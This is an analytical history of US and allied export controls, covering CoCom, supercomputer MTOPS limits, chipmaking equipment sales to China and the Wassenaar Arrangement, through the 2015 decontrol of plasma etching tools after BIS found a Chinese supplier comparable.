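Allied governments also defied Washington openly. In response to martial law in Poland in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, then extended them to foreign companies, including European firms supplying a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Some of these firms were building turbines with American technology, and that dependence should have made them obey. Their governments told them to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts, and according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

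### What unilateral strictness cost

The National Academies panel commissioned an estimate of what the controls cost the American economy in 1985:

| Loss | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Exports to other Western countries | 5.9 |
| Exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Research and development not done | 0.5 |
| Licences denied | 0.5 |
| Profits on foreign affiliates' sales | 0.5 |
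| Total | 9.3 |

The consultants estimated that the $9.3 billion in lost sales could mean nearly 200,000 fewer jobs and about $17 billion less national output. They compared the actual system with one in which every CoCom country applied the same controls, so the $9.3 billion is roughly the cost of having stricter controls than one's allies, not the cost of restricting trade with the Soviet Union. Nearly two-thirds of the lost sales were to friendly countries, where buyers could switch to a supplier with less paperwork.

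The panel warned that readers might dispute the assumptions, and said it had not based its recommendations on the figure. It had firmer evidence from a rule change for analytic instruments. In April 1984 the Commerce Department removed licence requirements from about half of the categories it had controlled, and eight months later it reimposed many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, the panel's analysts found that exports rose to about 7% above their expected level after the first change and fell to 12% below it after the second. These are short-run effects in a single industry, but they isolate the effect of the controls much better than the total does.

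Pentagon officials rejected the panel's conclusions. Stephen Bryen, the deputy under secretary responsible for technology security, said in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987) that the recommendations would "unwind what is a very effective program". The Defense Department had sponsored its own study of the controls' benefits in 1985. Its experts examined 79 rejected licence applications and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union between $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year, and cost NATO about as much in extra defence spending. But they assumed that refusing a licence kept the technology out of Soviet hands, without asking whether Moscow could get it elsewhere.

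A 1985 law on foreign substitutes had little effect. It required the Commerce Department to lift export controls on any item available from sources outside CoCom's control if 18 months of diplomacy had not cut off the supply. According to the National Academies panel, the responsible office and its predecessor completed 20 assessments in four years and found foreign availability in only three. The Defense Department could in practice veto findings it disliked, although the law gave it no such power.

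### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools from two allied countries. In 1987 American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet submarines had new propellers that made them much quieter and harder for NATO to follow. Investigators found that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned arms maker, Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, had sold the Soviets advanced computer-controlled milling machines, which had reached a shipyard in Leningrad.

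Toshiba at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. The French government later excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente was then in vogue, and that CoCom "did not work very well". The Soviet Union could thus shop among several allied suppliers, and each sale gave the other suppliers less reason to refuse.

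Companies in Japan and Norway had violated a control that the United States could no longer enforce alone, and Washington responded by punishing them. In the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred their parent companies from most federal contracts for the same period. Japan had already raised its own penalties for illegal exports. The Senate had voted for a much wider ban on Toshiba's products in 1987, but American manufacturers that bought Toshiba components lobbied against it. Catching up had given Toshiba some protection, because a wider ban would also have hurt its American customers.

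### How much the controls slowed the Soviet Union

Soviet agents obtained a great deal of Western technology despite CoCom. A Soviet defector gave French intelligence the Farewell papers, a set of documents on the acquisition programme. By the Soviets' own count, about 70% of the Western items they sought and obtained were under some form of export control, and the share was the same in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, when controls were looser. But they met only about a third of their requirements each year and paid at least twice the market price for illegal purchases, according to intelligence estimates. The National Academies panel concluded that controls raised the cost of such efforts and delayed them, but rarely stopped them completely.

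Estimates of the resulting lag vary widely. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, judged in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. The CIA's 1986 estimate was higher, at eight to nine years.

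The Soviets also gained less from stolen technology than a more flexible economy would have. Their engineers spent years copying a Western chip or plant, and by the time they succeeded the West had newer technology. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk missing them by trying a new process. In one set of instructions, British exporters of chemical equipment had to expand "open valve A" to tell operators to use both hands and make three turns anticlockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system did more than CoCom to hold the country back. A target country that is better at absorbing technology would gain more from the same leaks.

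### Leadership, fear or payment

The history of CoCom in the 1960s and 1970s roughly fits the idea that allied cooperation depended mainly on the American technological lead. The system worked reasonably well while the United States was far ahead and the list of controlled goods was short, and exceptions multiplied later, as the lead shrank. But the United States itself requested the most exceptions in the 1970s, when it wanted better relations with Moscow, and allied progress cannot explain that.

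The 1980s fit the pattern less well, because the allies tightened CoCom even though European and Japanese firms were stronger than ever. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they agreed to allow no exceptions for sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union, and in 1982 they held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years. By 1985 they had added semiconductor manufacturing equipment, robotics and certain machine tools to the list. They did this during a deep recession and the pipeline quarrel. The National Academies panel attributed CoCom's recovery to an underlying agreement that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology were a military threat. Washington did not get everything it wanted, however, and the allies settled a ten-year dispute over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones.

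As the Cold War ended, the Soviet threat faded within a few years and CoCom eased its restrictions. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that other members, particularly West Germany, were challenging American leadership. Although the United States still had the world's strongest computer industry, CoCom closed in 1994 because its members could not agree on which countries to target.

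American aid to Western Europe probably mattered most at the beginning. It had dwindled long before CoCom's best years ended, so it cannot account for the later cooperation. By the 1980s Washington was offering easier access to American technology instead. It gave licensing privileges to friendly countries outside CoCom that agreed to protect controlled goods, but some of these agreements covered only goods of American origin. A country could then keep its privileges while selling its own equivalents freely, which hurt American companies without denying the Soviet Union anything. The National Academies panel proposed a broader bargain, in which cooperating countries would maintain common controls on exports to the East and trade much more freely among themselves.

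Fear of the Soviet Union, the American technological lead and American aid all peaked in the early 1950s, so nobody can use this one history to separate their effects with confidence. But the later decades suggest that a shared threat decided whether the allies would cooperate at all, while the American lead affected how much more Washington could get from them. When its allies were technological equals, Washington could still lead them in a coalition against Soviet military power, but it could not make them give up a Soviet gas pipeline.

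### Supercomputers and a limit that kept rising

In the 1980s the United States and Japan were the main producers of the fastest computers. In 1984 they agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom's rules did not cover. Each government had only one major foreign industry to watch. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, describes how the agreement came under strain in 1993. The United States, which had the stronger industry, raised its control threshold to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's agreement. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500.

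MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, measured a computer's theoretical speed, which could differ a good deal from its speed on a real task. It was an early relative of the TPP measure that BIS now applies to AI chips. Exporters needed a licence for computers above the threshold. From 1996 the rules divided countries into four tiers by risk, and the figures in this table from that year onwards are the limits for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

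| Change announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, about one doubling a year. Between August 2000 and January 2002 it rose nearly sevenfold. Each increase followed a rise in the performance of ordinary products. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the civilian limit of 1996 would by then have covered most office computers. The National Academies panel had warned in 1987 that governments could not control "technological commodities" such as personal computers and memory chips, because too many companies made and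 sold them in too many places. One US customs officer posted abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

The larger problem was that buyers could network ordinary computers into a cluster, using software to divide a calculation into pieces for them to work on at the same time. Twenty machines of 2,000 MTOPS each add up in theory to 40,000, although they lose time passing data to one another. *Export Controls*, a December 2000 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a country the limit was supposed to restrain. GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines, which were no longer the source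 of the threat.

This happened without any country closing the research gap. India's engineers had connected ordinary products that the controls allowed them to buy, and had not learned to build a rival to the best American supercomputer. The argument's second premise, that foreign firms catch up and supply substitutes, is therefore too narrow. A control can also fail because the controlling state's own industry keeps improving the goods below the threshold and selling them everywhere.

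Clusters were still an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that they were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between disks and archives by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a purpose-built machine, while the State Department argued that clustering had made the controls unworkable. Both could be right, since a control too weak to stop a weapons programme may still slow it down and add to its work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that the latest increase would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to build for themselves.

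GAO also found that the government had relied too heavily on manufacturers' forecasts. The White House justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies that spring and found that only one, the American firm Unisys, was making them. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no computers in this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. Washington therefore gave up the control at this level of performance before any foreign supplier had undermined it. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability, and its senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do so.

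Commercial pressure had evidently moved faster than military analysis. Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and the administration's view of what it could still control, not on a list of military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Pentagon's military computing needs. A 2001 study by the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories had concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers.

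Enforcement below the limit was weak as well. After Washington refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM machines and installed them at Arzamaz-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Moving them to a commercial computing centre took two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute, which returned it. Christoff (2002) told Congress in *Export Controls* that China let American officials make few inspections and that about 700 checks on exported computers were overdue by early 2002.

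The last increase raised the American control level to 190,000 MTOPS, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, kept theirs at 28,000. For most of 2002, American companies could therefore sell some computers without a licence while their Japanese and European competitors still needed one for comparable machines. State Department officials feared that acting alone would make it harder to reach agreement on other controls. In December 2002 the other members adopted the American figure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

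## Chipmaking equipment sold to China, 1996 to 2008

While the US government was raising its export limits on computers, chipmakers in China were buying the machines to produce advanced chips. In 1976 the Defense Science Board had wanted the tightest controls on this kind of trade, because a country that acquires a factory can keep producing. The trade also tests two of the argument's premises, that a control weakens as foreign suppliers catch up and that allies cooperate less as they need American technology less.

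A GAO study of the trade, published in April 2002, concluded that the best plants in China had trailed American ones by 7 to 10 years in 1986 and by two years or less in 2001. GAO staff spoke to more than 170 people in universities, industry and governments, met managers from seven chipmakers in China and toured two of their plants. They also analysed the Commerce Department's licensing records and data from the Wassenaar Arrangement's secretariat.

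### Feature sizes, 1986 to 2002

GAO compared feature sizes, the width of the smallest details a plant can print on a chip. It measured them in microns (1 micron is 1,000 nanometres) and counted each reduction of about 28% as a new generation of technology. The last two columns of this table are derived from GAO's figures.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Ratio | Generations behind |
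|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Between 1986 and 1994–95, American plants shrank the features on their chips almost threefold, while plants in China managed less than twofold. The number of transistors that fit in a given area grows roughly with the square of the reduction in feature size, so by then an American chip could hold about 73 times as many as a Chinese chip of the same size, up from 25 times in 1986. Over the next seven years, plants in China shrank their features almost seventeenfold, and the American advantage in density fell to about twofold.

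The turn came soon after CoCom closed in 1994, but foreign investment in Chinese plants also grew sharply from 1995. Five data points are too few to separate the effects of these two changes, so they cannot show whether CoCom caused the earlier lag. GAO had no complete data for the years between those points, and its 2002 figures were estimates.

The Defense Department disputed GAO's last figure for China, 0.18 microns. It cited a November 2001 press release in which SMIC, then a new company, put its technology at 0.25 microns, which would leave China two generations behind. It added that SMIC and two other advanced plants, owned by Grace and Motorola, had no significant production in China that year. GAO replied that SMIC's managers had confirmed the 0.18 figure. The finding that China was only one generation behind therefore rested on a single company that had barely begun production. Even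 by the Defense Department's figure, plants in China had closed about three generations of the five-generation gap with American plants that existed in 1986.

The best plants were also not typical of the industry. About 87% of the chips that Chinese buyers wanted had features of 0.6 microns or larger, a technology that American plants had moved beyond by the mid-1990s.

### Foreign owners and foreign machines

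Foreign companies were responsible for most of China's catching up in chipmaking. GAO listed the eight newest major plants in China. Five were joint ventures with Chinese owners, and three belonged entirely to foreign investors.

| Plant | Founded | Foreign partner or owner | Chinese share | Smallest features (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Semiconductor | 1988 | Philips | 62% | 0.6 |
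| Shanghai Belling | 1988 | Alcatel | 64% | 0.8 |
| Shougang NEC | 1991 | NEC | 51% | 0.35 |
| Motorola | 1996 | Motorola | 0% | 0.25 |
| Hua Hong NEC | 1996 | NEC | 71% | 0.35 |
| Central Semiconductor | 1997 | CSMC of Hong Kong | 49% | 0.3 |
| Grace | 2000 | International investors | 0% | 0.25 |
| SMIC | 2000 | International investors | 0% | 0.18 |

The three plants without Chinese owners had the smallest features. American licensing may have contributed to this pattern. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had sometimes approved more sophisticated equipment for wholly owned subsidiaries of US companies in China. But an owner that licensing officers trust may later sell, as Motorola did when it sold its plant to SMIC in 2003.

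Beijing attracted investors in chip plants with free use of land and low taxes. It wanted China to become self-sufficient in chips, but Chinese toolmakers could not yet build equipment good enough for a modern plant, so the new plants bought their machines from American, European and Japanese suppliers. Applied Materials, then the world's largest toolmaker, earned about 2% of its 2001 revenue from plants in China and expected to earn 20% there in the following decade. American and allied firms had thus narrowed China's gap in chip production, but Chinese toolmakers remained far behind.

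The new plants could also serve the Chinese military. Several were foundries, and manufacturers in China and Taiwan told GAO they would make batches as small as 3 to 25 wafers for a single customer. The Pentagon considered the ability to make features finer than 0.7 microns critical to the military, and the processor in the new American F-22 fighter had features of 0.8 microns. By that standard, plants in China were already more than advanced enough. But defence experts told GAO that Chinese arms makers had trouble turning good components into reliable weapons, partly because branches of the industry seldom worked together.

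In a letter dated 17 January 2002, the Defense Department objected that nobody had shown these plants making controlled chips for the Chinese military. American licences limited what the buyers could make with the equipment and which customers they could serve. But GAO found that US officials in China had not checked any chipmaking equipment in five years, so they could not know whether buyers were obeying the conditions. The same day as the letter, the deputy under secretary responsible for technology security told a commission that advises Congress on China that a cutting-edge chip industry there would support military modernisation.

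### The Wassenaar Arrangement's design

The United States could not stop these sales alone, and the Wassenaar Arrangement gave it little help. CoCom's members had needed one another's consent to sell the most sensitive goods. In 2002, Wassenaar's 33 members had promised only to review exports of listed goods, avoid sales they themselves judged destabilising, and tell one another about some of their decisions. They had an informal understanding that exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea needed special scrutiny, although Russia's representative told GAO that his government considered Iran a "normal country". They had no such understanding about China.

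Members shared little information about chipmaking equipment. They had agreed to report approved sales in only one of the 26 categories of such equipment on the list. Those reports came twice a year and gave the total number of machines approved for each destination, but not the buyers. For the other 25 categories, members reported only refusals, also in half-yearly totals. An official in Tokyo or The Hague might therefore approve a sale without knowing that Washington had just refused the same customer.

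Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could approve a sale even if they knew that another member had recently denied it. Some export control regimes have a "no undercut" rule, under which members agree not to do this, but Wassenaar had none. A senior official of the arrangement told GAO that such a rule was the only realistic way to relieve the competitive pressure to approve exports.

The list was also out of date. Its threshold for chipmaking equipment was 0.5 microns, but American, European and Japanese authorities were licensing machines for China at least two generations more advanced. Of the changes that members made to the controls on chipmaking equipment and materials from 1997 to 2000, half relaxed or removed a control and a third added one. The Defense Department pointed out that the additions included etching and deposition equipment, which every advanced plant needs.

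A state that wants to tighten the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list must persuade every other member. SIA (2022), the trade association of American chipmakers, said that most members would refuse to add items in response to worries about one country, since they had agreed to control only goods connected with weapons. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* reports that many people consider the arrangement outdated and ineffective at controlling sensitive technology. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, individual members began in 2024 to adopt their own controls on critical technologies outside the arrangement.

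### Emcore and Aixtron

In May 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a metal organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD) reactor to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute in China. The reactor grows thin layers of materials such as gallium arsenide on a wafer. Manufacturers use these materials in chips for missiles and satellites, as well as mobile phones. US officials feared that the institute would use the reactor for military purposes.

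Aixtron, a German company, then sold the institute an equivalent machine. Emcore lost a sale worth several million dollars. The United States protested to the German government several times. GAO also found German MOCVD machines at two other Chinese institutes, in Beijing and Nanjing. Washington considered such exports to these institutes harmful to national security.

The case shows that a refusal achieves little when a second supplier's government disagrees. The United States and Germany were the only major suppliers of these machines, so a German refusal would probably have left the institute with very few alternatives. The case does not help explain the narrowing gap in feature size because, as the Defense Department pointed out, generations apply to silicon chips, and MOCVD machines make a different kind.

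US policy on MOCVD machines was inconsistent. The US government licensed exports of machines with similar capabilities to other Chinese buyers, including some exports by Emcore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) later announced that Emcore would pay $400,000 to settle charges of 71 violations involving MOCVD machines. According to the bureau's charging letter, Emcore had shipped some of the machines to Taiwan without licences and made false statements about exports to China and Taiwan. Emcore neither admitted nor denied the charges.

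Washington had refused to license sales of arsine and phosphine, two gases used in making chips, to the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing, but GAO's staff saw both in use there. An institute official said they came from European and Japanese companies, which GAO did not verify. The gases may instead have been smuggled from the United States, since the Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting chemicals that included them.

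GAO asked members of the toolmakers' trade association for cases in which they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of licence denials. They named six, and GAO could verify two. One was Emcore's, and the other involved a delay instead of a refusal. In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine for making masks from ETEC, a Californian company. Masks are the stencils through which a lithography machine projects a circuit. SMIC cancelled the order when the licence took too long and bought from Micronic in Sweden. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

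Such losses were a small part of the trade. From 1997 to 2000, the US government reviewed applications to sell nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and denied less than 1% of them by value. American companies were mostly selling alongside competitors from allied countries.

### The disputed aim of two generations

GAO measured American policy against the aim of keeping China's chip industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial plants, and found that the controls had failed. The government denied having this aim. But in March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration and a senior Pentagon official told GAO staff that Washington used licensing for this purpose, and the chairman of an industry advisory committee confirmed it.

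The Commerce, Defense and State Departments all replied that no such policy existed. They pointed to the regulations, under which officials judged each application individually and generally approved it unless the item would contribute directly and significantly to specified Chinese military capabilities, such as anti-submarine warfare. As evidence against the alleged aim, the State Department noted that the United States had approved equipment for Motorola's plant.

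GAO accepted that the regulations did not mention generations and changed its text to separate the written policy from the practice. But it noted that the Commerce Department's comments described limiting "certain exports" to two generations behind. Motorola's plant was also weak evidence for the State Department's position, because 0.25 microns was exactly two generations behind the American figure of 0.13. GAO probably had the stronger argument. Officials seem to have used two generations as a rule of thumb for some sales, without adopting it as a target for the whole industry.

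The State Department's more important objection was that without controls China would have obtained better equipment, sooner and with fewer restrictions, which it called "almost axiomatic." GAO replied that it was not appropriate to speculate. But the objection matters because a smaller gap does not prove that the controls had no effect. The low rate of denials suggests a modest effect, although the rate leaves out sales that companies never applied to make and buyers that gave up waiting.

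Neither the government nor the industry had properly studied whether foreign companies could supply the controlled equipment, and the government had made no formal assessment since 1987. Industry officials told GAO that an up-to-date study would find every machine needed to make chips on sale outside the United States, although they had an interest in that conclusion. The Commerce Department answered that all the producers were in Wassenaar countries, so finding that foreign companies could supply the equipment was unlikely to lead to lifting the controls. But the other Wassenaar members were not enforcing similar controls against China, so this was not a good reason to keep the American ones.

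### The gap in 2008

In September 2008 GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, reported that SMIC could make chips with 65-nanometre features, while American companies had reached 45. The ratio between the two sizes, 1.4, was about the same as in 2001–02, and GAO again put the lag at one generation, or one to two years. In 2002 the Defense Department, citing a study by the research organisation RAND, had projected that China might match the best commercial plants by about 2008, but China was still behind.

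One would expect a steady lag from a company that buys each generation of machines, and often the method of using them, after the leaders have developed both. SMIC had obtained memory-chip technology from the German company Infineon. In December 2007 it licensed IBM's 45-nanometre process for chips used in products such as mobile phones, and expected to start using it commercially in 2009. GAO did not try to estimate how much of the remaining lag export controls caused.

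The gap in tools was much larger. In 2006 chipmakers in China spent about $1.6 billion on foreign equipment, nearly 97% of their total equipment spending, and $56 million on Chinese equipment. Spending on Chinese equipment had more than doubled since 2003, and SMIC was testing advanced machines from two Chinese companies but had not yet used them in commercial production. China had no lithography machines of its own, and the United States had none at the most advanced level after a Dutch company bought its last competitive manufacturer in 2001.

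Most chip production in China was also well behind the most advanced plants. An industry estimate for 2006 put 82% of capacity four to seven generations behind and about 7% one generation behind or less. Chinese companies were adding capacity with second-hand machines, which could not make advanced chips but could make the older ones that the military generally used.

Washington responded to the trade in June 2007 with the Validated End-User programme, which let companies in China that it had screened receive certain controlled goods without individual licences. Three of the first five companies could receive chipmaking equipment or materials. Few exporters used the programme at first, and GAO recommended suspending it because Washington had no specific agreement with Beijing on inspecting the buyers. The two governments reached one in January 2009, according to GAO.

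Foreign competition also affected which goods Washington controlled. In June 2007 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for certain goods sold for military use in China that had not needed them before. The department had planned to cover 47 types of goods, but cut the list to 31 after asking the public, among other things, which items foreign companies already supplied. The final list left out several kinds of less advanced chipmaking equipment that China could get from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

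### Allied technology and allied views of China

Allied governments could undercut Washington only because their companies made machines as good as the American ones. Germany's view of the Hebei institute mattered only because Aixtron had an equivalent reactor. In lithography, Japanese and Dutch companies were ahead, and no American control could have kept China from buying machines that only they made.

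But the American technological lead does not explain why the allies had become less cooperative since the 1980s. Japanese toolmakers were already winning customers from American ones early in that decade, yet the allies added chipmaking equipment to CoCom's list by 1985. American toolmakers regained market share in the 1990s, but allied cooperation on sales to China weakened. If cooperation had depended mainly on the American lead, it should have improved.

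The allies' view of the target country fits the timing better. They had regarded Soviet acquisitions as a military threat, but according to GAO, the United States was the only Wassenaar member that found China's purchases of chipmaking equipment concerning. The Commerce Department proposed wording for GAO's report that said the same. The Defense Department objected that other countries were always willing to discuss American concerns, but GAO replied that this did not mean they shared them.

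Governments whose companies earn money in China, including the United States, have a reason to play down the danger, so it is hard to separate their commercial interest from a relaxed view of China. The political scientist Hugo Meijer, drawing on 170 interviews, argues that as Washington lost its ability to control the spread of military technology to China after the Cold War, more Americans reconsidered the balance between security and trade. Foreign competition may therefore have changed American attitudes as well as weakening American controls.

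Aixtron's later history supports the view that a government's judgement of the target country can change what it allows. In 2016 the German economy ministry withdrew its approval for a Chinese fund to buy the company for €670 million. The trade news site LEDinside, citing Handelsblatt, reported that American intelligence services had warned Berlin that the sale could give China technology with military uses. President Obama blocked the deal that December, and Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016) quotes a Treasury statement emphasising the military applications of Aixtron's knowledge and experience. China still wanted to buy from a German company, but the German government had become more cautious about China, at least after American prompting. The comparison with 1998 is imperfect, since selling a whole company transfers far more than selling one machine.

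## Plasma etching tools: a control relaxed in 2015 because a Chinese product matched

In February 2015 BIS found that a Chinese company could supply China with plasma etching tools comparable to the ones the United States controlled, in large enough numbers to make the control ineffective. In earlier disputes over chipmaking equipment, the rival machines had come from allied countries such as Germany. Washington could at least ask those countries' governments to refuse a sale, but it had no such option when the supplier was in the target country.

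### What the control covered

To make chips with fine features, an etching tool has to cut straight down into the film beneath the photoresist. A liquid acid eats the film in every direction, so by the time it had cut through a film 100 nanometres thick, it would also have eaten about 100 nanometres sideways under the resist, destroying a line 65 nanometres wide. A plasma etching tool fills its chamber with electrically charged gas and uses an electric field to drive the particles straight down at the wafer, which leaves steep walls. Engineers call this anisotropic etching.

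According to BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the American control covered tools that were designed or optimised for features of 65 nanometres or less and whose results varied by no more than 10% across the wafer (three standard deviations, excluding the outer 2 millimetres). If a tool at that limit cuts lines meant to be 65 nanometres wide, nearly all of them will be between 58.5 and 71.5 nanometres. Tools that varied more were exempt, but they would have been a poor choice for mass production.

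The control had no lower size limit, so a machine built for 14-nanometre chips was in the same class as one that could go no smaller than 65 nanometres. SMIC had been able to make 65-nanometre chips since 2008, when Chinese fabs still bought nearly all their equipment abroad. The United States therefore required licences for a capability that China's leading chipmaker had already bought. BIS explained that the tools could make chips for radars and satellite communications as well as for mobile phone networks and ordinary computers.

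### The legal test of foreign availability

BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* requires officials to find that a foreign product meets four criteria before calling it available. The table shows what each criterion means for China.

| Criterion | Meaning | BIS's finding on etching tools |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | China makes the product or can get it from a third country | A Chinese company made it |
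| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The supplier was Chinese |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough for China's military needs, so American exports would add little to its military potential | Sufficient, with no production figures published |
| Comparable quality | The product has the characteristics on the control list and is similar in function, technical approach, performance, maintenance and service life | Comparable, with no measurements published |

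The quantity requirement is much lower than commercial demand. In the earlier example, a Korean company could supply only 20 of the 100 etching machines that a Chinese chipmaker wanted each year. If the Chinese military needed the output of only ten machines, those 20 could be enough under American law, even though the chipmaker would still be 80 machines short.

Officials judge a foreign tool's quality first against the specification on the control list, rather than against the best American product. A Chinese tool that could barely produce 65-nanometre features would have the listed characteristics even if American tools could produce much finer ones. Officials may also consider any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, which gives them some room to reject a weak substitute.

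A product from a non-US source can still contain American parts. Companies that request an assessment are supposed to list the controlled American components in the foreign product, give their value, and say how much the product relies on American technology. But whether a source counts as non-US depends on where the supplier is.

Even after a positive finding, the president can keep a control for six months on national security grounds, and for up to twelve more if negotiations with the supplier's government are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the control. The U.S. Code (2014) set out a policy of eliminating foreign supplies through negotiation whenever possible. Negotiating made sense when the supplier was in West Germany or Japan, but in the etching case Washington would have had to ask Beijing to stop a Chinese company from selling to Chinese fabs.

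The procedure dates from the Cold War and has seen little use since. In June 2026 the regulations still named Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all now NATO members, among the "controlled countries" and provided for consultations with CoCom's members. The regulations apply only to controls imposed for national security, a limit that became important in 2022.

### From SEMI's claim to Wassenaar's decision

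On 16 July 2014, SEMI, the trade association of companies that supply chipmakers with equipment and materials, asked BIS to assess etching tools. In Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review* (2014), SEMI vice president Jonathan Davis complained that licensing was slow and expensive and that customers might hold the delays and uncertainty against SEMI's members, but he did not say that Washington was refusing many sales.

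The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the assessment on 8 September and gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the names of Chinese models, production and sales figures, test results and estimates of what the control cost American companies. SEMI called it the first such assessment in more than 20 years, and GAO had found none for chipmaking equipment since 1987. In August 2022 BIS still listed no other case on the programme's web page.

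BIS officials consulted other agencies and exporters, then visited a toolmaker in China and a foundry that was using a Chinese-made etching tool, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2015). The foundry visit was more informative because a tool in use is better evidence of a closed production gap than a prototype would be. But one foundry is weak evidence of how many others Chinese toolmakers could have equipped.

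BIS did not name either company, but Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015) reports that AMEC (Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment), a Chinese etching toolmaker, worked with SEMI on the case and that its cooperation "helped validate the foreign availability assertion". AMEC was probably the toolmaker BIS visited, though neither BIS nor SEMI said so.

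AMEC was helping its American competitors sell more easily in its home market. An executive at Applied Materials called the decision to relax the control "a big victory" for American toolmakers and their customers. AMEC's reasons are not on record, but it gained an official American judgement that a Chinese etching tool was as good as the controlled ones, which would have helped it sell to cautious fabs.

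The United States had promised to control everything on the Wassenaar list, so BIS could not simply drop the entry. It sent the State Department a proposal to put to the other members. In the meantime, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (May 2015) created a licence exception that let companies sell the tools, with related software and technology, to civilian buyers for civilian purposes without individual licences.

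The 41 Wassenaar members agreed at their December 2015 meeting to remove the entry because of a finding of foreign availability, according to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The United States deleted it from its own list on 20 September 2016, 26 months after SEMI's request. American etching tools then fell into a residual category that generally required no licence for export to China, apart from restrictions on particular buyers and uses.

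A year earlier, Wassenaar members had lowered the threshold for controlling lithography machines from a feature size of 95 nanometres to 45, which freed older machines and kept the control on better ones. They could have lowered the etching limit in the same way. Instead they removed it, which decontrolled American tools for the most advanced chips along with those for 65 nanometres.

### AMEC's American parts

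In July 2013, a year before SEMI's request, BIS admitted AMEC to the Validated End-User programme, a scheme begun in 2007 that lets screened companies in China receive certain controlled American goods without individual licences. According to BIS's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2015), the items approved for AMEC included pressure gauges, parts for wafer-handling systems, and components and accessories for etching tools of the controlled type. In October 2015, at AMEC's request, BIS added parts for MOCVD reactors, the kind of machine that Emcore had been unable to sell to the Hebei institute in 1998.

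The United States was therefore controlling complete etching tools while letting a Chinese company import American parts for its own. The approval does not show how many American parts AMEC bought, or whether it could have found substitutes in Japan or Europe. AMEC's tools probably contained some American parts, since a company has little reason to seek permission for parts it does not want.

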